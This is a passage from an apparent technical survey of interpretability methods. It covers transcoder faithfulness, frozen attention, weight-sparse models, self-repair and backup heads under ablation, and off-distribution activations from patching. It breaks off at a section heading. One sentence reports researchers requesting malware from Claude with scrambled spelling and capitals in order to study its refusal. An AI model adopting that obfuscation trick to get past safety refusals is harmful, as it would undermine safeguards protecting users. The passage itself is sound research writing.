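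Besides features, the graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the possible output tokens and the error terms. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing stops there. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

The error terms correct whatever the transcoder gets wrong, so the stand-in's output on the chosen prompt matches the real model's exactly. Even a transcoder with random features would produce this match, so it isn't evidence that the features are right. Hanna and Ameisen point out that the match holds only for that prompt, because the error terms are specific to it.

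Even a transcoder that needed no error terms could get the right output by different steps from the model's. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting algorithms, many of which produce the same ordered list in different ways. Olah adds that a transcoder has less freedom than the comparison suggests, because it has to match the model at every layer, not just at the end.

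### How closely the stand-in matches the model

Ameisen and colleagues checked their stand-ins in several ways. Except where the table mentions Claude, the results are for the 18-layer model.

| Check | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token agreement | How often the stand-in, without error terms or freezing, has the same top prediction as the model | 50% for the largest transcoder |
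| Reconstruction error | How much of the MLPs' output the features miss | 11.5%, and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Completeness | How much of the input to the graph's important nodes comes from features and tokens, as opposed to error nodes | 0.80 on one example graph |
| Replacement score | How much of the influence on the output can be traced all the way back to the prompt's tokens | 0.61 on the same graph |
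| Influence and ablation | Whether the features with most influence on another feature in the graph also affect it most when ablated in the real model | Spearman correlation of 0.72 over 20 prompts |
| Response to perturbations | Whether the same change sends the stand-in and the model in the same direction | Cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, lower after that |

The 50% agreement comes from a difficult test that includes only tokens the model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Even so, the stand-in often fails to reproduce the model's behaviour when it runs on its own, because small errors in early layers grow through later layers.

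The first four checks concern how much of the model's activity the features account for. Only the last two bear on whether the steps are the same in both models, and their results are mixed. A Spearman correlation compares rankings, so a value of 0.72 means that the graph is fairly good at identifying which features matter most to which others, but not that its edge weights predict the sizes of the effects. In the perturbation test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models and compared the results layer by layer. The two responses were similar at first but diverged over later layers, more in size than in direction. Larger transcoders reconstructed the model's activity better but were no more faithful on this test, and perhaps slightly less so.

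Error nodes can also hide the part of the computation researchers want to see. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude for malware, using scrambled spelling and capitals, Claude refused. The researchers could not trace where the refusal came from because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default. This matters when the model answers a question because something has switched off its "can't answer" features.

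### What frozen attention leaves out

Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph can show what information an attention head moved, but not why the head attended to the token that information came from. For example, Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude what year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Claude answered "B", and the graph traced this answer to the "B" that labels the second option. This explains almost nothing, because the graph doesn't show why the model attended to option B rather than A or C.

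*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) extended the method to such questions. An attention head scores how well two positions match by taking the dot product of a query from one and a key from the other. If the residual stream at each position is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. Researchers can then list the pairs that contribute most.

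For the multiple-choice question, the important heads responded to "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B, and responded more strongly when other features indicated that the model had to choose from a list. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to A or C, which changed the model's answer. But they could not fully explain how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from the question.

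The method can contradict a plausible guess, as another case from Kamath and colleagues shows. Claude answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. They expected the model to recall a banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of this. Instead, one set of attention heads responded when the colour matched the fruit, and another when it did not. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads' queries was enough to change "Yes" to "No".

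The extension has two drawbacks. Kamath and colleagues used a different kind of feature to keep track of individual heads, so the steps through the MLPs are no longer linear. The method also explains one attention score at a time, although a head's attention pattern depends on how the scores at all positions compare.

Researchers have since tried other ways of including attention. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, split the space in which queries and keys interact into a few interpretable parts. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replaced attention layers with thousands of simpler heads, few of which are active at once. The graphs in Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* combine these heads with transcoders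 for a small Qwen model and show which features led each head to attend where it did. These heads make the graphs more complete, but they are also trained stand-ins, so they may not faithfully represent the original model's attention.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a different approach, which is to change the model itself through further training that makes most of GPT-2's attention connections unnecessary. Across ten graphs, including some for IOI, the retrained model needed 16.1 times fewer connections between tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the attribution. These simpler graphs explain the retrained model, which may not work the same way as the original.

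### A transcoder that memorises an example

Olah's toy model shows how training can lead a transcoder to the wrong steps. The original network takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It uses two neurons for each number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so one neuron handles positive values and the other negative ones. Each output depends only on its own input number. When Olah trained a transcoder on random inputs, it learned almost exactly these features.

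Olah then repeated one input, p = [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …], so that it made up a small share of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that responds to p as a whole:

output from the feature = p × ReLU(λ(p·x) − b).

Here p·x is the sum of the first three numbers, λ is a scaling factor, and b is a threshold that keeps the feature inactive when the sum is small. The transcoder has used this feature to memorise the example p. The original network has no such feature and treats p like any other input.

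A small version with invented weights shows why this is hard to notice. It uses only the first three numbers, which are never negative. The memorising feature is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), and it adds its value to all three outputs. The transcoder also has a feature for each number, but these have shifted so that they are inactive on p. The first is ReLU(x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.6x₃), and the other two follow the same pattern.

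| Input | Correct output | Transcoder's output | Active units in the network | Active features in the transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 0, 0] | [1, 0, 0] | [1, 0, 0] | 1 | 1 |
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 1, 1] | [1, 1, 1] | 3 | 1 |
| [1, 1, 0] | [1, 1, 0] | [0.4, 0.4, 0] | 2 | 2 |

On p, the transcoder gives the correct output with one active feature where the network uses three units. This lowers the sparsity penalty every time p appears. The transcoder makes mistakes on inputs such as [1, 1, 0], but these mistakes add little to the training loss if such inputs are rare in the training data. Olah found that whether the transcoder memorised p depended on the frequency of p multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty.

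The two mechanisms respond differently to small changes in the input. If the first number rises by 0.1 from its value at p, only the first output rises in the network. In the transcoder, the memorising feature rises by 0.1 and raises all three outputs by the same amount. The Jacobian is the table showing how much each output changes with each input. For these three numbers, the network's Jacobian at p has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the transcoder's is all ones.

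Olah therefore added a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians, a method called Jacobian matching. Comparing the full matrices would take too much compute in a large model, so the penalty compares how they act on random vectors, which is equivalent on average. In the toy model, the memorising feature disappeared, but the ordinary features remained slightly distorted.

It is less clear how well this would work in a language model. A transcoder could match the Jacobian with features that have large weights but are barely active, satisfying the penalty without learning the right mechanism. A perfect match may also be undesirable, because if a model spreads each concept over many neurons that also represent other concepts, its Jacobian will contain side effects of this sharing that an explanation should leave out. Olah describes the work as very preliminary.

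Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked for the same kind of mismatch in real models. In one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's and the MLP's Jacobians was only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Nearly all of that came from features that closely matched a single neuron. The remaining features together reached about 0.05. They also varied more when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random seed, as we would expect if they depend partly on chance.

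Ameisen and colleagues found that replacing an MLP with its most active neurons worked worse than using a transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result at first, but after they added a simple trained correction to the neurons' output, the neurons reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did. This weakens the case for preferring features to neurons. The transcoders still reconstructed the MLP's output more accurately, so some of what they capture seems to have little effect on the model's predictions.

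Transcoders have advantages too. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase about three-quarters of the time, while single neurons almost never did. It is unclear whether the model itself represents the phrases this way. The Jacobian test is also limited to small changes around ordinary inputs. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest starting each feature at a neuron's weights so that the trained transcoder stays closer to the model. In the layer they studied, this raised the share of features whose input weights resembled a neuron's from 11% to 92%, with little loss of accuracy. They have not shown that the resulting features follow the model's steps.

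### When several steps become one

Cross-layer transcoders can also go wrong because their features write to many layers at once. Ameisen and colleagues gave them this ability because models often repeat a signal over several layers. For a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country, a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a chain of seven steps, all through "Copenhagen" features. The cross-layer version reduced these to features in the first layer, which made the graph easier to read. But the longer graph also showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features strengthening each other. The shorter graph hid this interaction, so it is unfaithful if the real model works that way.

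*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, shows the problem in a small network with a known mechanism. The network takes four true-or-false inputs and computes whether exactly one of the first two is true and exactly one of the last two is true. Its first layer compares the inputs within each pair, and its second layer combines the results. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but with enough pressure towards sparsity it used no second-layer features. Its first-layer features responded to whole combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly. A graph of this transcoder would show two one-step circuits instead of one two-step circuit.

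The training penalty favours this shortcut. It rises more when a new feature activates in a later layer than when an active feature writes to more layers. The usual penalty depends on the length of a feature's combined output vector, which grows with the square root of the number of layers if the feature writes equally strongly to each. A feature that writes to nine layers in this way has a vector only three times as long as a feature that writes to one, whereas nine separate features would add about nine times the penalty of one.

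The toy network has only 16 possible inputs, so a few features are enough to memorise all the answers. A language model has far too many inputs for that, so its transcoder may have to represent more of the intermediate steps. But there are some signs of the same shortcut in real models. In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders had similar numbers in every layer.

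The choice of transcoder can also change the explanation. When Gemma-2-2B recites the MIT software licence, it correctly predicts "sell" in a list of verbs. A cross-layer graph suggests that the model memorised the text, while a graph made with separate transcoders suggests that it combines general knowledge of grammar with a smaller amount of memorised text. Suppressing the second graph's features for present-tense verbs in the model changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence that the model could not have memorised. This is evidence of a general mechanism that is absent from the cross-layer graph, but it does not show how much of the prediction comes from memory, since nobody knows the model's true circuit for this prompt.

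Shabalin and Piotrowski report preliminary evidence from two cross-layer transcoders. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in the model. This fits the shortcut explanation, although a feature that resembles no single neuron could also represent a real combination of them.

### The dispute over weight-sparse models

A stand-in may work differently from the model, so an alternative is to train a model that people can read directly. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, so a researcher can follow them individually.

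Researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that could do it when the rest of the model was fixed at its average activations (mean ablation). These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability. The circuit for quotation marks uses two neurons and one attention head. One neuron detects that a quotation mark is present, the other records its type, and the head copies the type to the end of the string.

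A later replication with English stories also found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits, but it raised doubts about whether the search had found the models' real mechanisms. One test applied the search to a nonsense task that the model had no reason to have learned, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. This difference in size is somewhat reassuring, but the result means that the search can also produce a false explanation of how a model does a real task.

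Some parts also behaved differently in the circuit than in the full model. One head attended strongly to the person's name in the full model but evenly to all the tokens in the circuit. The circuit still worked because the only information the head moved came from the name.

The replication also ran the search 100 times on a simplified version of IOI, in which the two people in each sentence had different genders. Of the 77 circuits that did well on these sentences, many gave almost no probability to the right pronoun when both people had the same gender, whereas the full model gave it 81% on average. Those circuits apparently relied on a shortcut that works only when the genders differ.

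These results are strong evidence against relying on the search alone, but they do not show that all the original circuits are wrong. The replication mostly used zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used mean ablation, which they acknowledge is also an imperfect test. Gao and colleagues' best evidence comes from a separate experiment. They had found that one model judges how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over the preceding tokens. If so, a very long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. It did, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistakes. The search could not have produced this result by removing inconvenient parts, because the experiment used the full model.

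*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) supports the training method by reporting that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in weight-sparse models can be explained one by one, unlike the weights of ordinary models. This does not show that the search finds the weights a model uses for a given task.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary models for the same ability, which makes them impractical as replacements. Gao and colleagues therefore trained some sparse models alongside an ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate the internal states of one into those of the other. When they changed the recorded type of quotation mark in the sparse model and carried the change across, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. Researchers still have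 to check a bridged sparse model against the original, because it is another stand-in.

### Testing a graph on the real model

Ameisen and colleagues use their graphs to suggest hypotheses rather than as proof, then test those hypotheses by changing features in the real model. Many graphs never reach this testing stage, because only about one prompt in four gave satisfying insight.

One graph showed Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59 using one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit path weakened but the size paths stayed mostly intact. Claude answered 98 instead of 95, as we might expect if it had kept the approximate size but added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, but Claude answered 91. The experiment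 supports the division into separate paths but not a precise account of how the model combines them.

Some tests provide little evidence for a circuit even when they succeed. Suppose a graph shows feature A activating feature B, which activates feature C. With attention frozen, suppressing A is almost certain to weaken B, because the edge between them already measures how A's output affects B's input. Ameisen and colleagues call this result "nearly forced". Changes in C and the final answer are better evidence, because these effects have to pass through parts of the model that the transcoder only approximates.

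Their tests are also coarse. They usually changed groups of features, checked the direction of the effect, and chose the range of layers where the effect was largest. They often had to push features well past zero to change the answer, which carries its own risks. Such tests can confirm that a group of features has roughly the role shown in the graph, but they do not confirm each edge.

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, reduced one source of bias by using blind judgements. They traced circuits in an image generator and used the graphs to choose which features to change. People then compared the images from before and after the change without knowing which was which. In one experiment, the researchers tried to correct the model's tendency to give objects a particular colour. Changing features chosen from the graph worked more often than changing the target feature alone.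 It also destroyed the object less often than changing features chosen because they tended to be active at the same time as the target. The graph therefore contained useful information about how the features were connected, at least for this task.

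## When other components compensate for the one removed

Researchers test a circuit by changing components and measuring the output, whether they traced it in a stand-in or in the model itself. If ablating a component has a large effect, the component probably matters. But a small effect does not show that it is unimportant, because later components may contribute differently once it is gone and offset much of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair, although nothing in the model needs to detect damage.

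Suppose head A adds 3 units to the logit difference. Head B, in a later layer, adds nothing while A is working but adds 2 when a researcher ablates A.

| | Intact model | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of A | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Contribution of B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit difference | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Ablating A removes only 1 unit, although A supplied all 3 in the intact model. Ablating B removes none. A researcher who ablated one head at a time and kept those with an effect above 1.5 would leave both out of the circuit, even though the model needs at least one of them to do the task.

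A's direct effect is therefore 3, but its total effect is only 1. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two:

self-repair = change in the output − change in the head's direct effect = −1 − (−3) = 2.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while checking whether they had missed any heads in the IOI circuit. They ablated all three name mover heads at once and were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated path patching on the damaged model, they found other heads writing the correct name and called the eight strongest "backup name movers".

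The label describes what these heads do after the ablation. In the intact model, four of them behave much like name movers, two copy both names, one favours the first "John", and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues guessed that the compensation came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so trains it to work when parts are missing.

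In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one layer at a time. Ablating a layer removes its direct effect and also deprives later layers of its output, so they expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, but for most layers and prompts it was smaller.

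McGrath and colleagues traced the difference to two changes in later layers. In their examples, after they ablated one attention layer, another attention layer contributed more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top prediction, also lowered it less. These effects were strongest in the middle of the network, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. The researchers named the first change after the Hydra, the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Their model was trained without dropout, so self-repair does not require dropout, though dropout may still contribute to it in GPT-2.

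### Copy suppression

Part of the self-repair in IOI comes from heads that lower the right answer's logit. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of the circuit's two negative name movers, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7). Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers of GPT-2 small predict "love" again. L10H7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues estimate that this mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on general text.

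In IOI, the name movers raise the logit for "Mary" and the negative heads then lower it. Ablating the name movers leaves the negative heads much less to suppress, so they subtract less and the logit difference partly recovers. McDougall and colleagues measured this effect by recording each later head's contribution before and after the ablation, then dividing each head's change by the total change. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

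Backup heads attend more to a name when the name movers haven't already copied it. McDougall and colleagues could not fully identify the signal that controls this. They expected it to be the part of the name movers' output that raises the correct name's logit, but removing that part barely affected most of the backup heads.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

IOI and factual recall are narrow tasks, so Rushing and Nanda resample-ablated individual heads in several families of models on ordinary text. They found self-repair in many heads, especially in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction. They concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

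One cause they identified is not a compensating component at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final residual stream by a factor proportional to its size, a step called LayerNorm. Ablating a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, which scales up everything that remains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correct token has a logit of 15, that the head contributes 0.5 of it, and that the ablation increases the scaling by 2%. The new logit is

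1.02 × (15 − 0.5) = 14.79.

The loss is 0.21 instead of 0.5, even if every other component does what it did before. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they call the figure a rough indication.

They also found that a few neurons in the last MLP layer often account for much of the repair. Many of these neurons normally cancel part of an earlier head's output and stop doing so when that head is removed. The neurons involved differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

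Ablation can still help find circuits when other components compensate. A few components usually have far larger effects than the rest, so one whose measured effect shrinks by half may still stand out. For borderline components, inclusion in the circuit may depend on how much self-repair follows their removal. The risk of error is also greater on narrow tasks like IOI, where compensation can be almost complete.

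### Does the opposition exist before the ablation?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that compensate for an ablated one were already responding to it in the intact model, and that the ablation only reveals this. The term "backup" suggests instead that a component switches on when another fails.

An ordinary ablation compares two states, with and without the component, so it can't distinguish a switch from a gradual response. Ahmad and colleagues therefore vary the strength of the component's signal. They take pairs of prompts with opposite answers and define a dose, λ. At λ = 1 the component has its normal activation, at λ = −1 it has its activation from the other prompt, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between. They then measure how much a later component contributes to the right answer at each dose. Their proposed law is

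E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is the later component's contribution when the signal is neutral, and γ is how strongly its contribution depends on the signal. With own = 1 and γ = −2,

E(1) = 1 − 2 = −1 and E(0) = 1 − 0 = 1.

This component lowers the score by 1 in the intact model and raises it by 1 when the signal is gone. An ablation experiment would therefore record 2 units of repair, even though the component followed the same rule in both cases. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative γ a counterweight and one with a positive γ a relay.

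The law also fits a component that seems inactive in the intact model. Head B in the opening example would have own = 2 and γ = −2. These terms cancel at λ = 1, when A is working, so B contributes 0. At λ = 0, B contributes 2. If B were a true switch, its contribution would instead stay at 0 until A's signal fell below some level, and then rise.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this by having four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the preference for the right answer. The researchers varied these neurons and measured 81 later directions (single neurons or parts of layers and heads) whose weights promote or suppress words for truth or falsity. They report that 68 of the 81 follow the law, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at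 ½ and −½ fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model, where 1 would be perfect.

They then varied the two name movers in layer 9 of GPT-2 small. Ten heads of the published IOI circuit are in later layers, so this intervention can affect them. Seven of them follow the law and act as counterweights. The strongest is L10H7, the copy suppression head, with a γ of −0.89 compared with −0.13 for the next. Two of the other three heads showed no measurable response. The third, the other negative name mover, had a curved response that became linear when the researchers also controlled L10H7.

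The evidence supports a gradual response better than a strictly linear one. The count of 68 means the slope was reliably different from zero. The two extra doses lie between the fitted ones, so they show mainly that the response is smooth, and a curve through the same three fitted points predicted the extra doses better than the line did. Beyond λ = −1 the response levels off and the law no longer applies. The large models were tested on only one task, with the answer read at a single token, and the researchers chose the directions for their vocabulary, so the proportions are weak evidence about components in general. For the same reason, the results do not refute Rushing and Nanda's conclusion about ordinary text.

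The dose scale also shows why different ablations of one component can give different results. Suppose a head's activation is 6 on the present prompt and 4 on its partner, so the midpoint is 5. Mean ablation sets it to about 5, a dose of about 0. Zero ablation sets it to 0, which is a dose of −5 and may put the model in an off-distribution state, one that ordinary prompts would not produce. The dose from mean ablation also varies between prompt pairs. For one of the two name movers, it was neutral overall but fell outside the range from −1 to 1 for 40% of the pairs.

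### Ranking heads again after an ablation

If a backup head does nothing measurable in the intact model, testing the intact model more carefully will not find it. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove this with a small example. Let q be 1 when the main heads are working and 0 when they are gone, and let b be the backup's activation. The output is

q + (1 − q)b.

When q = 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of the backup, b. The backup then has no ablation effect and no gradient, like an irrelevant component. When q = 0, the output equals b, so it depends entirely on the backup.

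The method measures each head's ablation effect twice, first in the intact model and then after removing a chosen set of main heads. It ranks heads by how much the effect grows rather than by the second measurement alone, because a head that was important all along will also have a large effect after the removal.

On the IOI task, researchers removed the three name mover heads and tested how well different methods of ranking the remaining 141 heads picked out the eight documented backups. They scored each ranking by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Ranking by ordinary ablation scored 0.60, and the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. Ranking heads by their effects after the removal scored 0.76, while ranking them by how much their effects grew after the removal scored 0.94.

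The result depends on removing the right heads. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40. They also tested whether the heads their method selected compensate for the removed ones. Removing the name movers alone lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. When the researchers also held the method's top eight heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that they could not compensate, it fell by a further 0.90. An incomplete circuit responded differently from the full model to losing the name movers, and adding those eight heads to the circuit reduced this difference from 0.47 to 0.24.

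An AUC of 0.94 makes the ranking look cleaner than it is, because only 8 of the 141 heads are backups. Average precision, which gives more weight to the top of the list, was 0.56. The test also favours methods of this kind, since Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers. A measure close to theirs scored 0.97, though it requires knowing which names to compare. Outside IOI the evidence is weaker. The ranking agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests covering four groups of heads, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The researcher must also supply the main heads, so the method extends a circuit that someone has already partly found.

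### Compensation in larger models

The amount of compensation can vary with model size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared six Pythia models trained on the same data. They ablated heads that retrieve the right name in IOI sentences and split the compensation into three parts: weaker copy suppression, changes in other components, and final normalisation.

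The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, fully compensated for the removal of heads that contributed 0.5 logits and ended slightly above its original score. The largest, with 12 billion, still lost about 0.38 logits. One reason is that copy suppression normally subtracts about 1.1 logits in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so an ablation has less suppression to reduce in the largest model.

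In a further test they removed about 0.8 logits and held the compensating heads at their normal outputs.

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Measured loss | Loss with backup heads held | Loss with backup and suppression heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, an ordinary ablation would make the retrieval heads look slightly harmful, but holding the other heads in place reveals almost all of their contribution. This correction does not work in the three largest models, where holding both groups in place raised the loss by more than the contribution removed, because the held heads also affect later components. At least on this task, results from a small model are therefore a poor guide to how much of a component's contribution an ablation hides in a larger one.

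### Two general problems with counterfactual tests

Self-repair is an example of a problem that philosophers of causation have long discussed. Most circuit experiments rely on a counterfactual idea of cause, in which one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes two ways this idea misleads researchers who study neural networks.

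#### Causes that hide one another

Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. The bottle would have broken even if only one of them had thrown, so neither throw counts as a cause under the counterfactual test. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a network, it happens when two neurons each push a later component close to its maximum. Ablating either one alone changes almost nothing, so a circuit built from such tests omits both.

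If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first, hers breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. This is called preemption. A backup head is like Billy's rock, because it would produce the behaviour if the main head were removed. A circuit may include the main head and omit the backup. The diagram then correctly shows a route that the model uses, but a reader could wrongly conclude from it that cutting this route would stop the behaviour.

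Joint ablation helps with both problems, but preemption is easier to handle. Once researchers have found a main head, they can remove it and look again, as Gong and colleagues do. With overdetermination there may be no head to start from, so they have to search over sets of heads. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and nearly half a million sets of three. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* suggests a greedy search, which adds one component at a time, as a compromise. This search can still miss a pair if neither component has an effect alone.

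Another remedy is to use denoising as well as noising, because denoising can detect heads that are each sufficient on their own. More varied prompts also help, because a neuron for geographical terms and one for political terms may have the same effect on a narrow set of questions about countries but different effects on other prompts.

Graded interventions do not solve this problem. If B alone keeps a later component at its maximum, reducing A in small steps has no more effect than removing it at once. Graded interventions are useful after researchers have found the components, because they show whether one was already opposing another in the intact model.

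#### Chains that do not carry an effect through

The other problem concerns the arrows in a circuit diagram. A can affect B, and B can affect the output, without A affecting the output. Mueller gives a standard example in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder.

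Suppose that component A in a network lowers the right answer's logit by 2, and component B reads A's output and adds 2 back. Ablating B lowers the logit by 2. Ablating A removes both the reduction and B's correction, so the output stays the same. A diagram with arrows from A to B and from B to the output is accurate, but a reader would be wrong to conclude from it that the answer depends on A.

An effect passes from A through B to the output if every route from A to the output goes through B and A can set B to any of its values. Individual neurons or heads rarely meet these conditions, because many other components influence B and many routes bypass it. Mueller therefore advises reading each arrow as a claim about only the two components it joins.

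Joint ablation and finer doses can establish the longer claim only if researchers also measure A's effect on the output. Path patching can then test the particular route. In the example, changing only the copy of A's output that B reads would remove B's correction but leave A's harm, for a loss of 2 units. The route through B therefore matters even though A's total effect is zero.

Circuit searches often avoid such cases by keeping only components that change the final output, but this can remove the steps that explain how an important component works. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M included a feature that promotes the next number, with no arrows leading into it. Mueller reran the search, targeting that feature's activation instead of the model's output. The new graph showed features for specific numbers feeding into features for lists of numbers, which fed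 into features for increasing sequences. It also included features for numbers inside citations, which may reflect the many citations in the test data more than the way the model counts.

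## When an intervention puts the model in an unnatural state

Ablating a component can cause self-repair because other components respond to the ablation. Ablating or patching a component can also put the model in a state that no ordinary input produces. Researchers who use these methods to explain how the model works assume that it could have reached the new state by itself. If it couldn't, later layers may process that state in a way they never process ordinary text. They may still give the expected answer, so researchers can't rule out this problem from the output alone.

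### How natural values combine into an unnatural state

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that patching can produce such states even when every copied value is natural. Suppose that an activation has two coordinates and that all the natural activations for one class of input lie within a circle of radius r. Measured from the centre, one input gives the point (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). A patch that takes the first coordinate from the first input and the second coordinate from the other gives (r, r). Its distance from the centre is

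√(r² + r²) = r√2,

which is about 41% further out than any natural activation. The same thing happens with every shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates, as long as researchers try enough pairs of inputs.

Intervening on whole components can also put the model in an unnatural state. Resampling ablation gives an attention head a value from one real prompt while the other heads keep their values from another, and there may be no prompt that produces both. The risk is more obvious when researchers push activations beyond their usual range. Grant and colleagues note that Lindsey and colleagues multiplied some feature values by up to 15.

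Grant and colleagues tested how common the problem is in three popular methods: mean-difference patching, sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search (DAS). Mean-difference patching takes the difference between the average activations for two classes of input and adds it to a single activation. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds an activation from a small number of features, and the model can then run on the rebuilt version. All three methods produced activations that differed more from natural ones than natural ones differ from each other. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, found the same for a sparse autoencoder in a small Llama model. By their measure, the autoencoder's rebuilt activations were 1.99 from real ones, while two samples of real activations were 0.22 apart.

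### Distributed alignment search

A model often represents a variable as a direction in activation space, spread over many neurons, rather than as a single neuron. In IOI, for example, the variable might be whether the repeated name comes first or second in the sentence. DAS searches for such a direction.

1. Choose pairs of prompts, A and B, that differ in the variable.
2. Start with an arbitrary direction v of length 1. Calculate how far the activation on each prompt extends along v, and call these amounts p(A) and p(B).
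3. Run the model on B, but replace the part of its activation that lies along v: patched activation = activation on B + (p(A) − p(B)) × v.
4. Compare the output with the answer that changing the variable should produce, and adjust v to bring the two closer. The model's weights stay fixed.
5. Repeat with many pairs, then test v on new ones.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the model gives the predicted answer. DAS can learn one direction or several at once, but it selects them only for their effect on the output, so it may choose directions that the model doesn't normally use. A separate problem is that more flexible versions can match a model to almost any algorithm.

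### Harmless and pernicious divergence

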